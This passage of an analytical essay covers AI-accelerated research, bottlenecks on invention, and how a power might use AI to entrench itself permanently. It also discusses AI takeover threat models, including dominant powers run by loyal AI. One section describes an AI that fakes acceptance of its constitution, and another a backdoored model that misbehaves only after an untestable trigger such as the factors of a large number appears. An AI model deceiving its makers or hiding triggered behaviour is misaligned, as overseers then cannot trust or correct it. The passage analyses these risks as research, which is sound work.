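In this model, AI software has its own limit, somewhere between 6 and 16 years' worth of recent AI progress beyond the starting point. As software approaches the limit, *r* falls steadily to zero. Each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last, where *p* measures how much extra researchers get in one another's way. If *p* is 0.3, an illustrative value, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last when *r* is 1.2 and 23% more when *r* is 0.5. When *r* has fallen to 0.1, each doubling takes more than six times as long as the last, so the final steps would be slow even with an enormous AI workforce.

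In the simplest mathematical models, AI becomes infinitely capable within a finite time if *r* is above 1 and software can improve without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought paper, explains why this is unlikely even as an approximation. Each round of improvement takes some time (the "generation time"), and capability can become infinite only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

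The paper illustrates this with an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI systems do all the work of doubling the speed of computers, and that the first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. After four years, computers would be infinitely fast. But suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. Computers would then have doubled in speed only five times by the end of the four years, making them 32 times faster, and would continue to double four times a year.

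There is probably a limit to how far AI could shorten the period of disruptive novelty. People or AI systems can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Without progress in the slower areas, the faster ones would soon run out of improvements. The paper therefore suggests that AI progress may accelerate for a while, settle into faster exponential growth, and finally level off.

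The length of the period of disruptive novelty depends little on whether AI progress is infinite or just very fast. In the simple model without a cap, even ordinary exponential growth uses up 10,000 progress-years in 13 years. The length depends much more on whether fast progress in AI leads to equally fast progress in weapons, medicine, energy and everything else.

### Signs of faster research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The longest time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026. If the trend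 continued, the longest time horizon would reach about 2,000 hours, a full working year, in under two years.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler repeated part of the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

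AI that can complete longer tasks does not necessarily make research faster, so METR also looked directly at how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of this acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

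Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers this strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Some economists had argued that extra research labour would achieve little without more chips for experiments. A doubling of speed is evidence against the strong form of that view, since research labour had grown much faster than before and computing power had not. But a shortage of chips could quite possibly start to matter at three or five times the old speed. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two or three times faster even without a self-reinforcing explosion.

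The largest speed-up so far has been in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, so the recent rate is at least 68 times the average for those 34 years. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

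AI can produce mathematical results cheaply. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model had tried. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

Mathematics is close to an ideal case for AI, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. OpenAI's results suggest what might happen to a field in which thinking is almost all of the work, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly new devices will appear. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expects that some of the new ideas would turn out to be useful if people understood them or left it to AI to apply them.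 No one has yet lost power because of these proofs, and somebody still has to turn a theorem into a working code-breaking program or a better radar.

### Signs of bottlenecks

AI has improved less at research that is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics but difficult when nobody will know for years whether an answer was good. Epoch AI finds that progress on several measures clearly accelerated after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are hard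 to check.

Work inside companies may also be harder for AI than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap, but its size suggests that a model with a 27-hour horizon on a test cannot reliably replace a researcher for 27 hours.

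Benchmarks also leave out much of what AI researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even hard benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks with quick feedback, while researchers have to choose between research directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for experimental results.

AI research could also slow down if computing power stopped growing. Davidson notes that developers may discover many better algorithms only when they train larger models, so extra research labour might not be enough. METR did not find a bottleneck, which is some evidence against this.

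The bottlenecks may not last. Companies have had capable AI for only a few years, and factory owners took decades to rearrange their factories around electric motors. AI may also get better at choosing research directions and judging results. The evidence so far suggests a large speed-up in work that a computer can check and a smaller one in work that needs judgment. We can infer little from it yet about how fast physical technology will develop.

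### What thinking cannot speed up

Time spent waiting for experiments can cap how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a project takes ten years, nine spent thinking and one waiting for experiments. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take one year, so research would run ten times faster. A cleverer AI could speed it up further only by finding a way to use fewer or shorter experiments. If waiting took up a third of the project, research could run at most three times faster.

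Some waiting is very hard to avoid. To find out whether a drug lets people live ten years longer, doctors have to give it to people and watch them for years. Other experiments need equipment that takes a long time to build. The European physics laboratory CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, sent the first beam around it in 2008, and announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. A new generation of chips often requires new machines and a new factory, which takes several years to build even after the design is finished.

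MacAskill and Moorhouse explore this problem in a footnote, using an idea they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Extra researchers can first take on the tasks that people can do in parallel. Eventually only sequences of experiments remain, each depending on the result of the last, and more researchers have almost nothing useful to do. In this version of their model, the speed of progress depends on the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times as much effort makes progress about 13 times faster, and another ten-million-fold increase raises this to only about 25 times. These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a tenfold speed-up then no longer seems clear.

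With the footnote's lasting speed-up of about 13, a stock of 1,000 progress-years would take most of a century, however many AI researchers there were. This estimate may exaggerate the problem, because it rests on the assumption that all research eventually consists of these sequences, but it shows how an almost unlimited supply of thinking could have a limited effect.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's first reply to such worries is that slow fields need not hold back average progress. If mathematics, computer science and computational biology advance fast enough, the world could make a century of progress in a decade even with no progress in medicine or particle physics. This is a reasonable argument about the average, but the period of disruptive invention lasts until the slowest important field runs out of disruptive inventions. Suppose that computer science and biology each have 1,000 years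 of them left at their old pace, and that AI makes the first field 100 times faster and the second five times faster. Computer science would finish in ten years, but biology would take 200, so established powers would have to worry about new pathogens and new ways of changing people's minds for another 190 years.

The period of disruptive novelty could end long before full technological maturity. A civilization might need centuries to raise the efficiency of its power stations from 99% to 99.9% of the maximum possible, but that small improvement would not decide a war. Slow final improvements like this would prolong the period only if a disruptive invention required performance very close to the limit of what is possible, or if researchers came across such an invention by accident on the way.

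### How robots and industry could raise the cap

The limit that experiments place on the pace of research may not hold for long, because there are several ways to raise it. The cheapest is to plan experiments better. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if experiments were the only thing holding research back, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful ones. AI systems could also reanalyse old data, and laboratories could run a thousand variations at once.

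Simulation can replace some experiments entirely. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed about 80 years to do what it did in one. But AlphaFold learned from structures scientists had already found by experiment, so simulation works best in fields where people have already done a lot of slow experimental work. AlphaFold's predictions also leave out details that matter for developing drugs, such as how a protein binds to other molecules.

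Robots could do the remaining laboratory and construction work and build more robots. Adding machines to an economy now brings diminishing gains because people have to operate them. If AI-controlled robots could do nearly all human jobs, an industry could expand without waiting for workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this an industrial explosion and estimates that output could double every few years or even every few months. It cites organisms that copy themselves within days as evidence that even faster doubling is physically possible.

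*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, an online forecast, estimates how long this might take if AI makes few breakthroughs on its own. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) In this forecast, AI systems can train their successors without human help by 2028 to 2032, but each round of training still takes weeks or months. Growth in computing power slows at about the same time because chipmakers run short of machines and skilled workers. AI then takes two or three years to make robots useful for most jobs, and companies take another three to five years to convert their factories to build them. By 2034 to 2039, robot-run industry can build as much computing capacity as human-run industry. If it doubles every year, it can build 1,000 times as much by 2044 to 2050, and training a new model takes a thousandth of the time.

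The forecast is meant to show the latest likely date, and its author gives a 50% chance of a takeoff by 2032. Some commenters objected that it exaggerates the slowdown in computing, and that investors would start mass-producing robots before the robots were profitable. On the other hand, a robot industry that doubled every two years instead of every year would need ten more years to grow a thousandfold. The forecast also assumes no ban, pause or other disruption.

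In the simple model, if the cap on the speed-up is temporary, the length of the period depends mainly on when the cap lifts. Suppose the speed-up reaches a tenfold cap as before and stays there until year 20, when robots and new factories raise it at once to 1,000-fold. The first 20 years use up about 180 progress-years, and the remaining 820 of the 1,000 take less than ten months. Even a stock of 10,000 progress-years would run out by about year 30.

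Industrial growth has limits as well. People now use about 0.01% as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun. If energy use doubled every year, it would equal that sunlight in a little over 13 years, but the heat would become a problem sooner. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, fusion plants that produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the sun would eventually warm the planet by tens of degrees. Solar farms in space could collect over a billion times as much energy as the Earth's surface, but moving heavy industry there would take time.

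Some delays don't depend on machines. Robots can run a drug trial more cheaply, but they can't make patients age faster. Voters, courts and regulators may insist on checking an invention before anyone uses it, and governments may decide to slow AI down. In 2020, American regulators met to consider a Covid vaccine almost a month after its developer announced the trial results, possibly in part because they had to give 15 days' public notice of the meeting. Such delays would hold back peaceful technology more than weapons, since a government at war can waive its own rules.

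A confident estimate is therefore hard to defend. If thinking turns out to be the main constraint, or robots soon remove the others, most of the remaining disruptive inventions could arrive within a few decades. If lasting bottlenecks hold research to about ten times its old speed, the period could last from one to several centuries. It would last thousands of years only if a very large number of disruptive inventions remained and nobody managed to raise a low limit on the speed of research. The evidence as of 2026 makes it hard to believe that AI will have no effect on the pace of invention, but it does not yet show which of the first two outcomes is more likely.

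### A shorter period would be more turbulent

Faster research would pack the same number of disruptive inventions into less time. Suppose 50 disruptive inventions are spread evenly over the next 1,000 progress-years. One would arrive every 20 years at the old pace, and about every two years with a tenfold cap. In the model with no cap, half of the progress happens in the last year, so 25 inventions would arrive in that year, about one every two weeks.

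MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century unfolding ten times as fast. Less than seven months would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the American government would have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

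Speeding up technology is dangerous if people and institutions stay as slow as they are now, whereas nobody would notice if everything sped up equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speed-up to a world with ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help officials understand new inventions and choose between responses, but legislatures would still have to debate, and voters could still replace their governments only every few years.

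Established powers would also have less time to adapt. Europe's major monarchs survived three centuries of improving guns partly because they could copy one another's weapons. If research ran ten times faster, a country that took two years to copy a rival's weapon would finish 20 years behind, measured at the old pace of progress, and a small lead might become decisive. Governments enforcing arms treaties would face the same problem. The naval powers took eight years to close the loopholes in the Washington treaty. If amending a treaty still took that long, governments would be responding to weapons that were 80 years out of date by the same measure.

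## Whether power could be made permanent before invention ends

An established power could become permanent before invention ends if it were able to survive every invention still to come. It might do this in four ways. It could be so strong that no invention would let a weaker group overtake it, make every important discovery first, foresee discoveries and prepare for them, or stop research altogether. If any of these worked, someone could set up a permanent order during the years of rapid invention, and the length of that period would matter much less.

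A great concentration of power is not enough to make that power permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Rulers have lost power because they died, soldiers and officials deserted them, or outsiders defeated them. A permanent order would have to survive all of these threats as well as new inventions.

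### Too far ahead to overtake

A dominant power is one whose military and economic strength no rival or group of rivals can contest. Finnveden and colleagues consider a dominant power that can make as many reliably loyal AI systems as it wants and tries to keep control for as long as possible. They argue that nobody on Earth could overthrow it. Its subjects could not bring it down by going on strike, because AI systems would run its power stations and factories as well as its army. Plotting would also be difficult, because the dominant power would have the resources to watch everyone.

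By one estimate, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, one AI guard for each of the world's eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After a hundredfold fall, the guards would cost $7 trillion a year, and a world transformed by AI would probably be much richer than ours.

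Most of this surveillance might be unnecessary. The dominant power would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space, where they could grow strong out of its reach. It could tolerate hostile opinions, because critics would have no human soldiers to win over. It could also keep spare copies of everything it needed all over the world, so that only a worldwide attack could destroy it.

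Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about computer security, and this is a serious gap. Unlike human soldiers, copies of one AI system all have the same flaws, so an attacker who found a way to take over one copy might be able to take over all of them, however rich their owner was. The dominant power could guard against this by using several different designs, but it would then have to ensure that each one was loyal.

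The argument also starts with a power that is already dominant, and a large lead in some important technology might make a power dominant. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 paper, describes a state that gets far enough ahead in AI to stop every other AI programme by threats or force, though it presents the winner's internal stability as doubtful. A Forethought podcast from November 2026 discusses a similar possibility in space. Once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying, the United States could have around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and it might try to keep rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build the means of dominating space but not use them.

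### Making or foreseeing every discovery

A power that could not safely ignore new inventions might try to make them all itself. If it owned most of the world's AI researchers, it would make most discoveries first, but that might not be enough. Suppose 50 disruptive inventions remain and the power does 99% of all research, which gives it a 99% chance of making each discovery first. The chance that outsiders beat it to at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. To reduce that chance to 5%, it would have to do 99.9% of the research.

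These figures are illustrative. Outsiders who made a discovery first would still have to turn it into a working technology and use it before the power noticed and copied it, so close monitoring and a quick response could make up for the power doing a smaller share of the research.

The power would also have to control its own researchers. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that copies of each AI researcher could supervise it. The copies would spend much less time on the subject and would approve every new idea or design. Because the supervisors would know less, new ideas would be less likely to change their loyalties, but the supervisors might also not understand what a design could do.

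Foresight would help with some threats. A government that expects new weapons of some kind can spread out its forces and keep backups without knowing the details. But a specific defence usually requires specific knowledge. Someone who predicted in 1935 that physicists would one day build a vastly more powerful bomb could not have told a government to look for uranium enrichment plants. A power may have to do most of the work of inventing something to foresee it well enough to defend against it, so good foresight probably depends on a lead in research. Bostrom adds that foresight helps only when some effective action is available.

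### How AI could enforce a constitution

A power safe from outsiders could still change as its leaders died or changed their minds. MacAskill's Forethought essay, which draws on Finnveden and colleagues, describes how a dominant power could use AI to keep a constitution in force indefinitely.

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives this system the means to enforce the constitution. The AI might run the country itself, or all police and military AI systems might obey the constitution and ask this AI to settle disputes.
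3. It stores copies of the AI in many places.
4. It regularly reloads the original AI to check that the working systems, which learn and change, still have their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means. A stored mind can hold far more than a written text. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology, but an AI that had spent years discussing hard cases with a country's founders could give a good estimate of what they would have said. If scientists learn to emulate human brains, a ruler could store a copy of himself.

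Keeping the stored copies intact is the easy part. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being damaged in a given year, the accidents are independent, and engineers repair damaged copies every year to match the majority. The chance that most copies are damaged in the same year is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 2 billion with 11. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack would be likely to destroy them all.

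But an AI with perfect memory can still change its goals. To govern, it has to keep learning about a changing world, and what it learns might change what it wants, as often happens with people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. AI systems that do routine jobs could be reset periodically to a tested state. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original AI, explain the situation to each in a different way, and see whether they agree. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, a cautious institution could avoid it and perhaps forbid everyone else to study it.

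These precautions work better against random errors than against shared ones. A vote among copies removes mistakes that only a few make, but an argument that misleads one copy may well mislead the rest. The original would also need a longer briefing as the world changed. After a thousand years it might have to learn so much that whoever prepared the briefing would have a lot of influence over its answer.

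### Which steps depend on alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers intend. Storing and copying an AI does not depend on alignment, but the other steps do. If training gives the AI a slightly wrong goal, the backups will preserve that goal, and comparing the AI with the original will not reveal the error, because the original has it too. An AI that only pretended to accept the constitution would be especially dangerous once it commanded an army.

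Testing might not reveal that an AI will later misbehave. Finnveden and colleagues describe an AI that behaves badly only when it sees something its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a certain very large number. It could pass every test and then misbehave years later, when someone found the factors. To rule this out, the AI's makers would have to understand its internal workings or supervise it whenever something unprecedented happened.

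Finnveden and colleagues think that a lasting institution needs only a fairly easy kind of alignment. Its AI systems could be about as capable as people, and their values would only have to be close to those of their makers. They could also be slow and expensive to check, because a dominant institution could ban faster and less trustworthy competitors. Before the institution became dominant, however, a government that spent years checking its AI might lose to one that did not.

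*Algorithmic A-Legality*, a 2025 paper, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because no regime can frighten an AI agent into obedience or inspire it with patriotism, and people who lose their jobs to AI may turn against the government. This is a real danger for a dictator whose AI is unreliable, but one who solved the alignment problem would not need to threaten or inspire AI systems. Failing to solve it would not necessarily restore ordinary human politics, since Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world.

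### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler who starts with temporary power could make it permanent by extending it repeatedly. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40. If each period is long enough to prepare for the next, their rule could continue indefinitely. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

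Ten such periods would last 10,230 years. But if the leaders had a 90% chance of getting through each one, they would have only a 35% chance of getting through all ten. To stay in power indefinitely, they would have to keep reducing the risk. If the risk halved each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have an 81% chance of never losing power.

Beginning this way is easier than building a permanent order all at once. Leaders could spread the work over centuries, improve their AI systems as they learned more, and decide later which values to fix. They might take the first steps without any plan to rule forever. Finnveden and colleagues note that if AI packed many wars and upheavals into a few years, human leaders might need a much more stable order just to live out their own lives. Once they had surveillance and ways to check AI systems, making that order last much longer might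 take little extra effort.

The point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have passed it. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on its constitutional values, some of those values could last for an extremely long time.

### The odds of staying open

If the world has even a small fixed chance each year of entering a permanent order, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. This is sometimes called an absorbing-state argument, because the world can enter the state but not leave it.

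But *q* could change over time. Suppose it starts at 0.5% and falls by 1% of its value each year, perhaps because countries get better at stopping would-be dictators. The yearly risks then add up to only 0.5, and the world has about a 61% chance of remaining open forever. However, *q* might rise sharply while AI was transforming the world. If it were 3% a year for 30 years, the chance of getting through those years without a permanent order would be only 40%. The risk during a few dangerous decades could therefore matter more than the average risk over thousands of years.

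The order might also be less permanent than it looked. If *q* is the yearly chance that such an order forms when none exists, and *r* is the yearly chance that an existing one collapses, the world will spend a fraction *q*/(*q* + *r*) of its time under one in the long run. If *q* is 0.5% and *r* is 0.1%, this is 83% of the time, although each order would last only a thousand years on average. Very stable orders will therefore be common if they are possible, but this calculation assumes that they are.

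### Stopping invention

A world government could also protect itself by banning research, which Bostrom counts as a form of permanent stagnation. This might be the simplest way to keep an order unchanged, because an AI enforcing a constitution would rarely have to judge an unfamiliar case if nothing new were invented. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years if it gave up technological progress. But it might then be unable to leave Earth before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable in one or two billion years.

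A small yearly risk that a ban on research fails would also add up over time. Bostrom says a plateau in technology is less likely to last over longer periods. To make a ban permanent, its enforcers would need to keep lowering the yearly risk of failure, as MacAskill's imagined leaders would.

### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

People often cite Japan as a country that gave up an important invention. In his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637, and took this as proof that people can control technology. In *a giant step back* (1979), Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's reviewer enjoyed the story but doubted that an oddity from a closed feudal country during a long peace could prove so much.

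Japanese historians have since rejected the story itself. As Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?*, a 1588 decree required villagers to surrender all their weapons, but its main purpose was to control who could carry swords. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for driving animals off their crops. Records from the Matsumoto domain in 1687 show that villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and villagers there had 586 by 1836. These figures also contradict Hoffman's remark that the shoguns disarmed the population.

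The government was more successful at limiting how people used guns. Villages kept track of their guns and could refuse one to anyone they did not trust. Lords and villagers generally understood, informally, that neither side would shoot at the other, so protesters fired guns as signals. The great uprising of 1637–38 was an exception, but a new lord soon returned the 324 guns his predecessor had confiscated from the surviving rebels.

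Tokugawa Japan is therefore poor evidence that a government can abolish a useful invention. Gunsmiths stopped innovating because the wars had stopped, so their example does not show that a ban would have worked against determined inventors. Japan does show that a political order can last for centuries while its subjects own dangerous weapons, provided they have little reason to use them against it.

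### When rulers block inventions

Clearer cases come from nineteenth-century Europe. Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I, who ruled from 1825 to 1855. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that rulers may turn down inventions, even ones that would give them more to tax, because the resulting upheaval can make a ruler easier to replace.

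In their model, a ruler decides whether to allow an innovation that multiplies output by *α*. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler. The ruler has an advantage *μ* over challengers, and blocking the innovation multiplies this advantage by *γ*, because nothing has disturbed the old order. However, blocking also gives citizens a reason to prefer a new ruler who would allow the innovation. The ruler's chance of staying in power is ½ + *μ* after allowing it and ½ + *γμ* − (*α* − 1) after blocking it, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 100%. The ruler allows the innovation if

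*α* × (chance of staying after allowing it) ≥ (chance of staying after blocking it).

The table shows the results for an innovation that raises output by 10% (*α* = 1.1) when *γ* is 3.

| Ruler's advantage (*μ*) | Chance of staying after allowing | Chance of staying after blocking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 50% | 40% | Allow |
| Moderate (0.35) | 85% | 100% | Block |
| Very large (0.5) | 100% | 100% | Allow |

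A weak ruler has to allow innovation, or citizens will probably replace them with someone who does. A completely secure ruler can allow it and enjoy the extra revenue. Rulers in between have the most reason to block it, because they are safe only as long as nothing changes. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why the secure landowners of Britain, and later Germany, accepted industry while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted it. They also find that rulers are more likely to block innovation when they have more to lose, for instance because they collect large rents from land.

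If the model is right, a fully secure world government would have little reason to ban research. A government that was strong but not yet safe would be most tempted to ban it, and a government in the early stages of lock-in escape velocity might be in that position. Longer lives could increase the temptation, since a ruler who expected to live for a thousand years would have more to lose.

Foreign rivals have often made it too dangerous for rulers to keep blocking innovation. In the model, if the ruler with a moderate advantage faces a 50% chance of invasion after blocking the innovation and a 45% chance after allowing it, allowing it is the better choice. Russia began building railways on a large scale after losing the Crimean War, and Japan industrialized after American and European powers forced it to open to trade. Russia's rulers had been right that industry was dangerous to them, since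 it helped to bring about the revolution of 1905, but by then they had more reason to fear falling behind other countries.

Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretation of these cases speculative and say it needs proper statistical testing. It is also easy to conclude in hindsight that a ruler who accepted industry must have felt secure. But there is fairly direct evidence that some rulers opposed railways for political reasons, and that military defeat or foreign pressure changed their policy. A world government would not face this pressure. Even in the model, though, blocking does not stop progress completely, because new rulers always allow the innovation when they take power. A permanent ban would require the same rulers, or successors who agreed with them, to stay in power forever.

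### How rapid progress would affect each route

Rapid progress would make it easier to become dominant. Suppose two countries develop the same military technology, but one is three months ahead. If each country's strength doubles every year, the leader is always 19% stronger than its rival, but if it doubles every month, the leader is always eight times as strong. MacAskill therefore expects that an intelligence explosion could turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage.

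However, this advantage would soon disappear when progress slowed. If both countries reached the same limit, the follower would catch up three months after the leader stopped improving. To make its position last, the leader would have to use its advantage to gain something more durable, such as territory, most of the world's industry, or control over its rival's research. A leader that hesitated might reach technological maturity with no advantage.

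Rapid progress would also make research harder to supervise. James Tillman, writing for Forethought in November 2026, explains that some recent AI models keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they used on any task in training. If an inspector spends $1,000 testing such a model and finds nothing dangerous, someone else might still get a dangerous result by spending $10 million. This would help a power that owned most of the world's computers make discoveries first, but would also make it harder for that power to know what everyone else could discover.

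Foresight would become less useful because there would be less time to act on it. If research ran 100 times faster, ten years' warning would shrink to about five weeks. A ban on research would be easiest to impose early, before AI systems did most of the research. Fast progress therefore favours a power that quickly becomes dominant, and makes it harder for a power that isn't dominant to manage a steady stream of inventions.

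### Doubts about a sudden takeover

Robin Hanson, who doubts that any single power will take over the world, argues in a post on Overcoming Bias that immortality would not give AI systems stable values or dominance. Companies, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but programmers know that it tends to stop working well. Many immortal beings could also go on competing with one another. Hanson thinks MacAskill's prediction depends on one AI quickly becoming more capable than all of humanity, which he considers unlikely.

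Part of this objection would not apply to AI-enforced institutions. Companies change partly because new people replace the founders, whereas an AI-enforced institution could keep consulting its founders' views. Hanson's point about software is harder to answer. Old programs often fail because the world around them has changed, and an AI that learned its values in one century might make bad judgments in the next even if nobody had altered it.

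On takeover, Finnveden and colleagues reply that no single AI would have to leap ahead, because AI about as capable as people would be enough. They argue that a large majority of the world's powers could set up a lasting institution together. Eric Schliesser objects on Crooked Timber that this assumes something close to world peace. MacAskill describes how one country could become dominant without such an agreement, but this depends on very fast progress, so Hanson's doubt applies here too.

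Power might also become permanent gradually. A few powerful countries might use AI to enforce a narrow treaty, such as a ban on one terrible weapon, and then extend it over many decades. They could agree on the ban while disagreeing about nearly everything else. But opponents would have time to notice and resist, and each extension would need the consent of governments that could still refuse.

Hanson is more worried about institutions that people might create to keep the future open. MacAskill suggests in his 2022 book that the world might need to limit competition for a while so that people can reflect on their values before making irreversible choices. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to do this could itself lock in the world's values, probably much sooner than competition would. Finnveden and colleagues accept that some stability may be necessary to prevent a worse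 lock-in, and they suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an institution would need most of the technology that a permanent dictatorship would, so much would depend on who could change its instructions.

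## Whether mature technology would favour attack or defence

If nobody makes their power permanent first, several rivals could reach technological maturity together. Whether the strong could then conquer the weak would depend on how the best possible weapons compare with the best possible defences. Either could prove stronger, but no later invention would reverse the result. Castles protected lords until better cannon arrived, whereas at maturity a fortress that could withstand the best possible weapon would never face a better one.

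### Defining the balance

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis asked how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends, and whether striking first is an advantage given the forces both sides already have. Two decades later, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann used only the first question to define the balance. They divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 billion of forces to defeat $1 billion of defences, the balance is 3 to 1.

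Critics objected that scholars had no agreed definition of the balance between attack and defence and no way to measure it, and Glaser and Kaufmann wrote partly to answer them. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still asks whether there is a meaningful balance that affects how likely and how severe wars are. Governments have misjudged it even for weapons they already had. In 1914 Europe's armies had owned machine guns and barbed wire for years, yet most of their leaders expected attackers to win quickly. The effect of weapons that nobody has built is much harder to judge.

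The balance between attack and defence also depends on what the attacker wants. An army may be unable to occupy a city that one missile could destroy, and a country that is safe from both invasion and missiles may be easy to hack. Mature technology could therefore favour attackers in some kinds of conflict and defenders in others.

### If defence is much cheaper

If defence dominated, even a weak power could keep what it held. MacAskill points out in Forethought's essay that castles and trenches once gave defenders a large advantage, but that new ways to attack eventually overcame it. At technological maturity, no new ways to attack would appear, so powers could keep their initial shares indefinitely. Owners could still trade territory or give it away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one. If groups could claim star systems by reaching them first, those with the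 most power early in space settlement might own nearly everything from then on. Auctioning the systems would favour whoever was richest at the time.

Conquest would then stop being a cause of change, but each territory might still change through elections, new laws or revolution. If there were 1,000 independent territories of equal size, a tyrant who seized one would control only a thousandth of the total. However, the other territories could not overthrow the tyrant by force, because the tyrant's territory would be as well defended as theirs.

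In Assadi's historical parallel, farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the major continents, but for a long time they could not reach remote islands such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean. The sea in effect gave the islanders a strong defensive advantage, so they could keep a way of life that would have lost out elsewhere. Better ships ended that protection. If defence had the advantage in a technologically mature civilization, no later invention would end it, and the civilization's members could ignore their competitors for as long as they liked. Variety among territories would therefore survive, though openness within each territory would depend on its own politics.

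### If attack is much cheaper

When attack takes far fewer resources than defence, even a power that wants peace has a reason to strike first. Suppose two equally strong powers hold 50 provinces each, and each year one province changes hands, with an equal chance of going either way. One power will eventually own all 100, after 2,500 years on average. If each conquest makes the winner stronger, this will happen much sooner.

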